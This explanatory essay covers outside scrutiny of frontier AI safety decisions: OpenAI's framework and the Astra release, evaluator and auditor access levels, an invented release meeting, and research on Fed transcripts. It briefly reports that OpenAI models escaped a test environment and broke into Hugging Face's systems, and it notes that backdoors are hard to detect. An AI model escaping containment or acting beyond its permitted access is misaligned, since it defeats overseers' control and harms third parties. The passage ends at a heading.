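# Outside observers and independent scrutiny of frontier AI safety decisions

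## Who makes safety decisions about frontier AI, and what is an observer?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Each must repeatedly decide whether to continue training a model, use it inside the company, release it, restrict it or halt work on it. Such a choice is a safety decision when it depends on the model's risks. Several developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.

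Most people who take part in safety decisions about frontier AI work for the company developing it or sit on its board. Outside scrutiny lets other people see or check those decisions. An observer, in the ordinary sense, attends a body's meetings without a vote, as environmental groups do at United Nations climate talks. Other outsiders test models, read internal records or interview staff. How much any of them can learn depends first on who inside the company makes the decisions, and when.

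### From training to release

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because the company published several statements about it in the weeks before its release on 3 September 2026. The procedure for safety decisions comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

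The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, so the first safety decision may come months before launch.

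OpenAI staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A second report, the Safeguards Report, covers how harm could occur, how well each protection works and what risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, using the test scores as evidence but not as the sole basis for its decision. After reviewing the safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections too weak and propose others.

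The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI has also said that its leaders will brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but the framework does not require the committee's approval for a release.

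Astra passed through this chain several times. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. OpenAI had another reason for caution because, in July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

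OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the rest of the sequence. After the July incident, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. It now declared Astra its first Critical model, judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. It released Astra two days later.

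Outsiders can date these decisions, but they cannot tell from that post who made them, because OpenAI wrote "we believe" and named no person or committee. This matters because, under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the post of 1 September, the company classified the model, described the safeguards such a model needs and judged Astra's to be good enough. Its conclusions may have been right, but OpenAI both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

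OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, is the newest account of the procedure. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but the word "may" leaves unclear which determinations reach either body. The staff's role is equally hard to see. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

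OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. In it, the company commits to documenting its justification for accepting a model's remaining risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risk.

Governments get involved late, if at all. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The arrangement is voluntary and involves no licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A month earlier, all five developers named above had agreements for pre-release testing with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation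 (CAISI), which had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On paper, the agencies may test a model but not forbid its release. The arrangement could be stricter in practice, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.

### The case for letting outsiders in

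Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for outside scrutiny in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. They wrote that good governance of AI is partly an information problem, and that developers hold most of the information. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It may also miss things, since nobody inside one company will think of every way a model can misbehave. Outsiders can check the developer's claims and find what it overlooked.

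Bad scrutiny, the paper warned, is worse than it looks, because it creates a false sense of security. The example was Enron, whose auditors failed to report a continuing fraud. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed six requirements under the acronym ASPIRE:

- Access to the model and to information about its development and use.
- A searching attitude, meaning that scrutinisers hunt for unknown problems and do not stop at a fixed list of tests, which a company can learn to pass.
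- Proportionality, so that riskier models get more scrutiny.
- Independence from the developer.
- Resources, including time, money and computing power.
- Expertise, which no single team will have across every risk.

The paper specified at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model is deployed. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical, and the American order offers agencies at most 30 days.

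The 2023 paper was mainly about what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and what effects they have. By January 2026 the argument had shifted to companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether its developer is managing risk, since even a model that is never released can cause harm. It proposed that auditors examine how companies make safety decisions, using governance records and staff interviews as well as technical access. It added that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

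Brundage and colleagues also proposed four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first matches current best practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even these advocates of auditing do not claim that an outsider could rule out such deception today.

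There are three common objections to outside scrutiny. The first is that people may voice doubts less freely, or move the real discussion elsewhere, when an outsider is in the room. The second is that outsiders may see trade secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, accept that outsiders who work on a developer's premises will come across sensitive information, sometimes by accident. The third is security, since every extra person with access to a model, or to knowledge of how to build it, is another way for it to leak.

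Vetting outsiders, supervising them and limiting what they can take out of the building can reduce the last two risks, and companies already accept such terms with their financial auditors. These measures do little to protect candour, because an outsider's mere presence can make people speak less openly.

### Five outside roles

People discussing AI oversight often use "observer", "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely. The roles differ in what a person in each may do and in what happens if the company refuses.

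| Role | What the person may do | What the access rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Attend meetings without a vote | The body's own rules or an invitation | An environmental group at UN climate talks |
| Evaluator | Test a model | Usually an agreement with the developer | CAISI's tests of unreleased models |
| Auditor | Check a company's claims and practices against a standard | A contract, which a law may oblige the company to sign | The yearly independent audit that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires of large frontier developers |
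| Inspector | Enter premises and examine what is there | Legal authority | US federal inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Embedded assessor | Work with internal systems, staff and records, usually on site | An agreement with the developer | A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents |

An evaluator might report that a model can write working cyberattacks. An auditor would ask whether the company then kept the commitments in its safety framework. Both can do their work without being in the room where executives discuss the result. That discussion may be the only thing an observer sees. The observer hears colleagues argue over a test but cannot rerun it.

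Embedded assessors come closest to combining these kinds of knowledge. Charnock and colleagues define these assessors' access as comparable to that of the developer's own staff who do similar risk work, and say it could include meetings and messaging channels. But an embedded assessor needs the company's agreement to be there. When the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved. An inspector with a statutory right of entry does not need the company's consent, although the statute still limits what the inspector may examine.

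### The parts of an access regime

A body's access regime is the set of rules on who may observe it, what observers may see and say, and who may exclude them. Anderljung and colleagues noted that whoever decides on access effectively holds a veto over the scrutiny. Two people with the same title can have very unequal access, and comparing the rules one by one shows whether they do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to seek independent expert opinions for its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI decides whether to consult outside experts and which ones to choose.

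How much an outsider can observe also depends on which meetings they attend. An outsider with a seat at the Safety Advisory Group would hear the group develop its advice, but would not see the chief executive accept or reject it.

Observers need the relevant documents, and time to read them, as much as they need to attend the meeting. Someone who gets the Safeguards Report as the meeting opens can follow the discussion but can hardly check it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give assessors any further information they ask for, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with them.

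Some regimes let observers speak at meetings, while others only let them watch and listen. If a test was badly designed, an observer who can speak can tell the group before it makes its recommendation, while one who can't can only write it down. Outsiders can also contribute without attending, as under OpenAI's 2025 framework, where an outside expert's opinion becomes part of the analysis that goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

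Somebody must also have the power to close a session to observers. During its tests, Astra found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it published its results. No sensible company would discuss the details in front of observers. But if the company alone decides when to close a session and doesn't have to explain why, it can also close one because the discussion is merely embarrassing.

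Publication rules determine what observers may tell the public. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive material from an assessor's report. The assessor would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The terms of an assessment can also be secret. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework under which agencies would test frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

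The last part is whether anyone has to respond. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, a published plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, and escalation of serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. Without a duty to respond, an outsider's warning may change nothing even if it is correct and on record. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and an outsider's warning is no more binding unless the rules make it so.

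## How does watching a meeting differ from seeing what a decision rests on?

An outsider can ask to see the proceedings of a safety decision or its substance. The proceedings are the meeting's attendance, agenda, debate, votes and minutes. The substance is what the decision rests on, meaning the evidence, the standard applied to it, the options rejected, the dissent and the reasons. An outsider who attends the meeting sees most of the proceedings but often very little of the substance.

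Political scientists make a similar distinction. Mansbridge (2009), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, separated transparency in process from transparency in rationale. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) explain her terms in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*. Transparency in rationale means publishing a decision with the facts and reasons behind it, while keeping the deliberations and negotiations secret. Transparency in process means releasing information, live or afterwards, about the actions that may affect the decision. Their example of transparency in rationale is the Swedish parliament, where the parties usually settle a vote behind closed doors and then defend it in open debate.

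According to *Political representation* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, Mansbridge wanted less openness about process and more about reasons. She argued that representatives need room to negotiate and to deliberate tentatively. But her argument depends on how people choose those representatives. In the working-paper version, Mansbridge (2008) argued that citizens can spend relatively little effort monitoring someone whose goals already match theirs and who has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Where interests conflict, monitoring and sanctions are the appropriate tools.

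Mansbridge's argument for closed doors applies only partly to the executives who decide on frontier models, because the public does not choose them and they have commercial reasons to release the models. They may need room to think aloud as much as legislators do, but outsiders have less reason to take their decisions on trust.

### Which kind of openness makes people accept a decision?

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy*, compared the two kinds of openness in an experiment with upper secondary school students, which the journal *Governance* published in 2014. Each student read a story about a school conference. In it, representatives of the students and teachers met the school's principal to set rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on formal complaints against teachers. The researchers randomly gave each student one of five versions:

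- The conference met behind closed doors and announced its decisions without reasons.
- It met behind closed doors, and the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- The representatives explained their reasons, and students could also have watched the meeting through a web camera, but the story included no extract from it.
- The story added an extract in which the representatives appealed to common interests and acknowledged each other's good arguments.
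- The extract instead had the representatives making demands and threats to get a deal.

The students then rated the closed meeting without reasons as less fair than every other version. Explaining the reasons afterwards improved the ratings about as much as filming the meeting did. The researchers found no significant difference between the closed meeting with reasons, the filmed meeting without an extract and the filmed meeting with bargaining. Only the version with respectful discussion was rated fairer than the closed meeting with reasons.

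All three filmed versions also included reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how much watching matters to people who never get an explanation. The researchers were also cautious about generalising. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *When does transparency generate legitimacy*, they called the idea of a straightforward link between openness and acceptance naïve.

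De Fine Licht also tested a harder decision, in which health authorities stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation to spend more on adolescent psychiatry. De Fine Licht and Naurin report that trust in the health service was highest afterwards among people who had learned nothing about who decided or how. This may be because people dislike watching anyone weigh health or life against money, even if they accept that somebody must. A later experiment of hers, with over 1,000 participants, also found that the effects of openness vary between policy areas, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). However, a German survey experiment, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, found that secret negotiations reduced public support for the resulting policy.

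A decision to release a dangerous model is more like the health case than the one about phones, because it sets possible deaths against commercial and other benefits. A company that explained such a decision openly might well lose some trust. That isn't a good argument for secrecy, because these experiments measure whether people accept a decision or trust the people who made it, and people can accept a bad decision. The students would presumably also have liked a polite, well-reasoned discussion of a badly designed test. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that decision makers can gain from merely appearing open.

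### Seeing the advice and seeing the outcome

Economists have asked whether openness makes decisions better or worse. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) separates information about an adviser's actions from information about their consequences. The adviser in his model wants to appear competent, so if observers can see her advice, she may ignore her private beliefs and say what they expect a competent person to say. She has more reason to try to be right if they can see the consequences.

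Prat's distinction differs from Mansbridge's. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that Prat's "action" covers the decision, the process and the reasons together. Publishing an adviser's reasons does not solve the problem Prat describes, because she can give conventional reasons as easily as conventional advice.

As a simplified example, suppose a model is safe with probability 70%. Half of all advisers are competent and always right, and the rest toss a coin. Nobody knows which kind an adviser is, including the adviser herself. Suppose also that every adviser follows her signal, meaning she reports what she privately believes about the model.

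Competent advisers then say "release" 70% of the time, and coin-tossers 50% of the time. Out of 100 advisers, 35 competent ones and 25 coin-tossers say "release". An observer who sees only the advice should therefore raise her belief that the adviser is competent from 50% to 35/60, or 58%. Only 15 competent advisers say "hold", compared with 25 coin-tossers, so "hold" should lower that belief to 15/40, or 37.5%.

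Now suppose the observer also learns whether the model was safe. All 50 competent advisers are right, along with 25 of the coin-tossers. If the adviser was right, the observer's belief that the adviser is competent rises to 50/75, or 67%. If the adviser was wrong, it falls to 0, because competent advisers never make mistakes. Whether the advice was "release" or "hold" no longer affects this belief.

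These figures depend on advisers following their signals, but the first pair of figures gives them a reason not to. An adviser who privately believes that the model is unsafe has only a 56% chance of being right, since she may be a coin-tosser. If observers will see only her advice, saying "hold" leaves her with a reputation of 37.5%, while saying "release" gives her 58%. She and everyone else in her position therefore say "release", and observers soon realise that the advice means nothing. Out of 200 models, advisers who always say "release" let through all 60 unsafe ones, whereas honest advisers would have let through 15.

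If observers will also see the outcome, honesty is better for her reputation. "Hold" gives her a 56% chance of being right and an expected reputation of 37.5%, compared with 44% and 29% for "release".

In his full model, Prat works out when honest advice can survive, given what advisers know observers will conclude from it, instead of assuming that advisers are honest. Competent advisers in the model can be wrong, and they may recognise one kind of case better than another. In his main analysis, observers always see the outcome, but seeing the advice as well can do harm when one recommendation is much better evidence of competence than the other.

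His abstract numerical example can be restated as a release decision. Half of all models are safe. Competent advisers always recognise a safe model but are right only half the time about an unsafe one, while other advisers are right half the time about both. Recommending "hold" can then only hurt an adviser's reputation. If the model was safe, she has shown that she is incompetent. If it was unsafe, she gets no credit, because competent advisers do no better than others on unsafe models.

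Every adviser therefore says "release", and advisers are right half the time. If observers could see only whether an adviser was right, and not what she recommended, advisers would follow their signals and be right 62.5% of the time. Prat calculated that the problem disappears in this example if competent advisers can recognise at least three-quarters of unsafe models.

A company cannot hide that it has released a model, but it can keep each adviser's recommendation confidential until the results are in. Prat notes that the more than 30 countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding, and that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a decision until officials have carried it out. However, observers will be tempted to break any promise not to look, because once an adviser has spoken, they always learn more about her by seeing what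 she said.

Prat also found that the more likely observers are to see outcomes, the more of the advice they can see without doing harm. That is a problem for AI, because when a model is held back, observers often can't see what release would have done. In the worked example, an adviser who said "hold" stays at 37.5%, rather than rising to 67% if she was right or falling to 0 if she was wrong. Releases can mislead observers too, since a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years.

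Suppose, in the same example, that observers learn nothing about models the company holds back, and that the danger of an unsafe model comes to light after release with probability *d*. An adviser who privately thinks the model is unsafe can then expect a reputation of 0.35(1 − 0.5625*d*)/(0.6 − 0.075*d*) if she says "release". This exceeds the 37.5% she gets for "hold" unless *d* is at least 74%. So if the danger stays hidden in more than about a quarter of unsafe releases, she can expect a better reputation by keeping her concern to herself.

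Real advisers also care about the harm they might cause, which should make them more honest than this. Prat's evidence for his theory is only suggestive, and studies of real committees are a better test. He cites research finding that American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. His theory could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the two kinds of fund.

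### An invented release meeting

In an invented example, a company is about to release a model called Heron. Its seven-member safety panel meets for 50 minutes. An outside observer, Ruth, may attend but not speak, and she has not received any papers.

The head of testing reports that Heron "came in under the line" on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A panel member asks whether the testers used the final version of the model. "Near enough," says the head of testing, and the chair moves on. The product director mentions that a competitor will launch on Thursday. The panel votes six to one to recommend release, with extra monitoring.

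Ruth now knows who attended, how long they spent on the biological test, who asked about the model version and how short an answer he got. She knows how each member voted. She also knows that somebody brought up a competitor's launch date in a meeting about safety. She does not know whether Heron is safe, or whether the panel had good grounds for thinking so. For that she would need several things that nobody displayed or read aloud:

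- Test records. These show that Heron succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%.
- The threshold and its history. "The line" was 20%. An earlier draft of the test plan had put it at 15%, and Ruth would want to know whether the company changed it before or after seeing the results.
- Rejected options. The testers had offered to run another 200 attempts, which would have delayed the launch by three weeks. Someone else had proposed releasing Heron only to vetted customers.
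- Written dissent. One tester had written a memo arguing that a trained biologist could get much more out of the model. The panel never received it.
- Later results. Only these can tell Ruth whether the monitoring worked and whether anyone used Heron to do harm.

Nobody at this meeting lied. Heron's result of 18% was below the 20% line, but the uncertainty in that result was far larger than the gap. Ruth could not have worked that out by watching the meeting, but an analyst with the test records could have done so in a few minutes without meeting any of the panel.

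### What the files leave out

The files also have gaps. The minutes might record that the panel reviewed the test results and recommended release, with one member opposed. That would be accurate but would leave out the words "near enough", the competitor's launch and the chair's decision to move on. An observer in the room can notice pressure, haste or ignored dissent that nobody recorded.

People who expect outsiders to read their files may also write less down. Sweden has had a constitutional right of access to official documents since the eighteenth century, and de Fine Licht and Naurin describe a tradition of oral communication that developed around it. One critic said the law gives Swedes "the right to examine empty cabinets". In 1994, a commission investigated how far Sweden's defence authorities had cooperated with NATO during the cold war, despite the country's official neutrality.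 It had to go to London for some of the most important documents because the Stockholm archives did not have them.

Meetings can become just as empty. After television cameras arrived at meetings of European Union ministers, the European commissioner Margot Wallström said that "we are gaining weight", because the private lunches beforehand had become much longer.

Even advocates of auditing do not rely on documents alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote a document and what incentives that person had. They recommend staff interviews partly to compare the written procedure with what people actually do. An interviewer might hear about the "near enough" exchange if somebody remembered it and was willing to repeat it.

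What Ruth saw is still weak evidence by itself. The panel may have spent weeks reading the test results before its short discussion, and the tested version of Heron may have differed only trivially from the final one. Attending the meeting is most useful for showing her what to ask for next. Because she heard the question about the model version, she would know to request the record of which version the testers used. Someone who had access to thousands of files but hadn't attended might never think to look for that record.

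### Matching access to conclusions

What an outsider can responsibly claim about a decision therefore depends on what she has seen, as the following table sets out.

| Type of access | Claims it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A silent seat without papers | Who attended, what they said and how they voted | Whether the evidence justified the decision |
| Published reasons | How the company justifies its decision, and whether that fits its safety framework | Whether those were the real reasons, and whether the evidence supports them |
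| Dated thresholds and decision records, including rejected options and written dissent | Whether the company applied the standard it had set, and which doubts decision makers had received | Whether the standard was strict enough, and anything people kept off the record |
| Test records | Whether the company reported its results accurately, and how uncertain they were | Which dangers the testers failed to look for |
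| The model itself | Whether independent tests find dangerous abilities | How the company weighed the results |
| Staff interviews | Whether people followed the written procedure, as they remember it | What they forgot or chose not to mention |
| Results after release | Whether visible harm occurred and safeguards held | What a withheld model would have done, and whether a good result was luck |

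In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed more formal ways of matching the access outsiders get to the conclusions they draw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) covers only outsiders who test models. It defines three access levels by what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have.

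At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings (black-box access). They also get versions without safety training and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. This is enough to find obvious dangers, but finding none is much less informative, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible questions.

AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators train the model further on their own data and see the probability of each word in its answers. Further training can bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show, so finding no danger is better evidence that there is none. The company also describes its own testing methods in detail.

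At AL3, evaluators have white-box access, so they can examine and change the model's internal workings. They also receive the company's full test reports and transcripts, so they can check its claims. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for large jumps in capability when the release decision depends on the test results. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a company's closed model.

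More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for a lack of another. For instance, evaluators who can only query a model will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves), even if the company gives them all its training data.

The levels are also meant to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code accepts best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that other readings are possible and that they had only public information about what access companies allow.

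All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so their access fell short of the lowest level on time alone.

Ruth could answer only some of her questions through access to the model. An evaluator at AL3 could run the biological test on Heron another thousand times and read every internal test report. She would still not learn why the panel turned down a three-week delay.

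Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to cover such questions because they apply to the whole company.

| Level | Time | What auditors get | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
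| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, decision records, incident information and interviews across departments | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample they examined, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, internal safety communications and authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
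| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that no one has thought of |

The levels are partly meant to guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. An auditor makes one when she draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about what she examined, for instance because she tested a model before the company relaxed one of its filters. An AAL-1 audit can rule out only some of these errors, so outsiders can learn little from it about the company as a whole.

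An AAL-2 audit would probably have found the main weakness in the Heron decision. Auditors at that level repeat a sample of the company's tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and look for selective reporting. They would have seen the 9 successes in 50 attempts. They would have found the proposed delay if someone had recorded it, and the tester's memo if they had sampled it or it had come up in an interview.

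Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 audits in early 2027 at the earliest. They estimated very roughly that the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. Both sets of levels are proposals based on existing practice, expert judgement and, for the AALs, comparisons with other industries. A good test would be to plant errors in a company's records and count how many the auditors catch at each level.

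AAL-3 comes closest to giving an outsider both Ruth's seat and the files she lacked. Auditors would review major decisions as the company made them, with continuing access to internal messages about safety. Brundage and colleagues still expect that someone who believed the company would take any opportunity to deceive its auditors would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

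## How do decision makers behave when they are watched?

People who know that outsiders will see what they say may prepare more carefully, but they may also keep their doubts to themselves or have the real conversation elsewhere. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 its members learned, to their surprise, that outsiders would be able to read almost every word they had said.

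### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The committee's 19 members are the seven governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. All of them speak at its eight meetings a year, but only 12 can vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They recorded over the tapes, but only after typing up the discussion almost word for word and filing a copy. Members believed that no verbatim record survived, and most learned of the transcripts on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while a congressman, Henry Gonzalez, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

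Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had opposed this. He told Congress that members tested ideas on each other and often changed their minds, and could not do so if their half-formed thoughts would soon become public. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". James Madison likewise thought the Constitutional Convention of 1787 had succeeded partly because it met in secret.

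The episode is useful to researchers because members neither chose the change nor saw it coming. They believed their words were private until the autumn of 1993, but from November they could assume that anyone would be able to read them five years later. The Fed published the votes and a short account that named no speakers both before and after 1993. The change let outsiders connect each remark to the person who made it.

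*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares meetings from 1989 to 1997, before and after the 1993 change. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted. The researchers used the transcripts to record whether each member disagreed with Greenspan aloud and whether they then voted against him. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud, even when the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

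*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts from the same data. In the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, members voiced disagreement in 48 of 325 opinions, or about 15%. In the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997, they did so 27 times.

The votes provide a check on this result. The Fed had always published them, so the new policy gave members no reason to vote differently, and Meade and Stasavage found no change. If members had come to agree with Greenspan more often, dissenting votes should have become rarer too, although they were already so rare that a small fall would have been hard to detect. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote for his proposal anyway, which would have looked inconsistent in a transcript.

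A spoken objection matters on this committee even when the speaker votes with the majority. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the final decision has historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996, wrote that a view would not prevail unless it swayed the chairman, but that an argument could fail at one meeting and shape the decision at the next. A member who stays silent gives up the chance to influence later decisions in this way. Meade and Stasavage suggest that Greenspan's views may have dominated policy as a result, but they did not test whether the committee set worse interest rates.

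### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for a benefit of transparency as well as a cost. They studied the 19 members who were serving when the policy changed, covering the four years before and the four years after, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first discuss the economy, for which they have spent weeks gathering information, and Greenspan said little in this part. They then discuss policy, where Greenspan spoke first and the others had to react. Extra preparation should therefore show up mainly in the discussion of the economy, and conformity mainly in the discussion of policy.

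The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numerals. They also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each statement as a mixture of them. They used it to measure how wide a range of topics a member covered and how closely her choice of topics matched her colleagues'.

On average, members' contributions to the policy discussion became 30% longer after the change, and members cited 45% more numbers, but they made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. It looks as if they were reading out prepared remarks. However, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. The economy and the habits of economists were also changing.

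To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues compared members with little experience at the Fed to members with a lot. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from a published transcript, because outsiders know less about their ability. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession. The table shows how newcomers' behavior changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the policy change.

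| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics, on one of three measures | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have brought more data and raised a wider range of subjects. After Greenspan stated his view, they spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and stayed closer to their colleagues' topics. Their estimated probability of dissenting fell by about three percentage points relative to the veterans', a small change compared with the fall in questions.

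Hansen and colleagues tested their findings by pretending that the policy had changed in October 1990. They found almost no significant effects from this imaginary change. However, their estimate for numbers cited when discussing the economy was about as large as the estimate for the real change, though too imprecise to rule out chance. The 48% is therefore weaker evidence of extra preparation than it appears. The share of time newcomers spent on data when discussing the economy is stronger evidence, because it rose by 24% relative to veterans after the real change and did not rise after the imaginary one.

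The evidence of conformity also depends partly on how the researchers measured dissent. They estimated it from the topics members talked about. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed, newcomers again appeared to dissent less than veterans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To test whether newcomers contributed more or less overall, Hansen and colleagues adapted PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other important pages. They counted a member as influential if others, especially other influential members, later took up her topics. Newcomers' influence rose after 1993, including their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

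That conclusion is plausible, but this measure cannot fully separate leading from following. A newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would want to discuss next would also look influential. Influence over the topics of a debate also does not show that the committee reached better decisions.

### A laboratory test

Mistakes are easier to measure in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) gave members of small committees private clues of varying reliability, let them talk and then had them vote. Members had a reason to appear competent to an outside audience. The researchers varied how much the audience could see, from the committee's decision alone to the individual votes and the discussion.

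Openness made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote, though participants revealed more than the researchers' theory had predicted. Hansen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of conformity, and it supports that half of their findings. It could not have detected the other half because the experimenters handed out the clues, so participants could not get better ones by working harder beforehand.

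### Where the discussion goes

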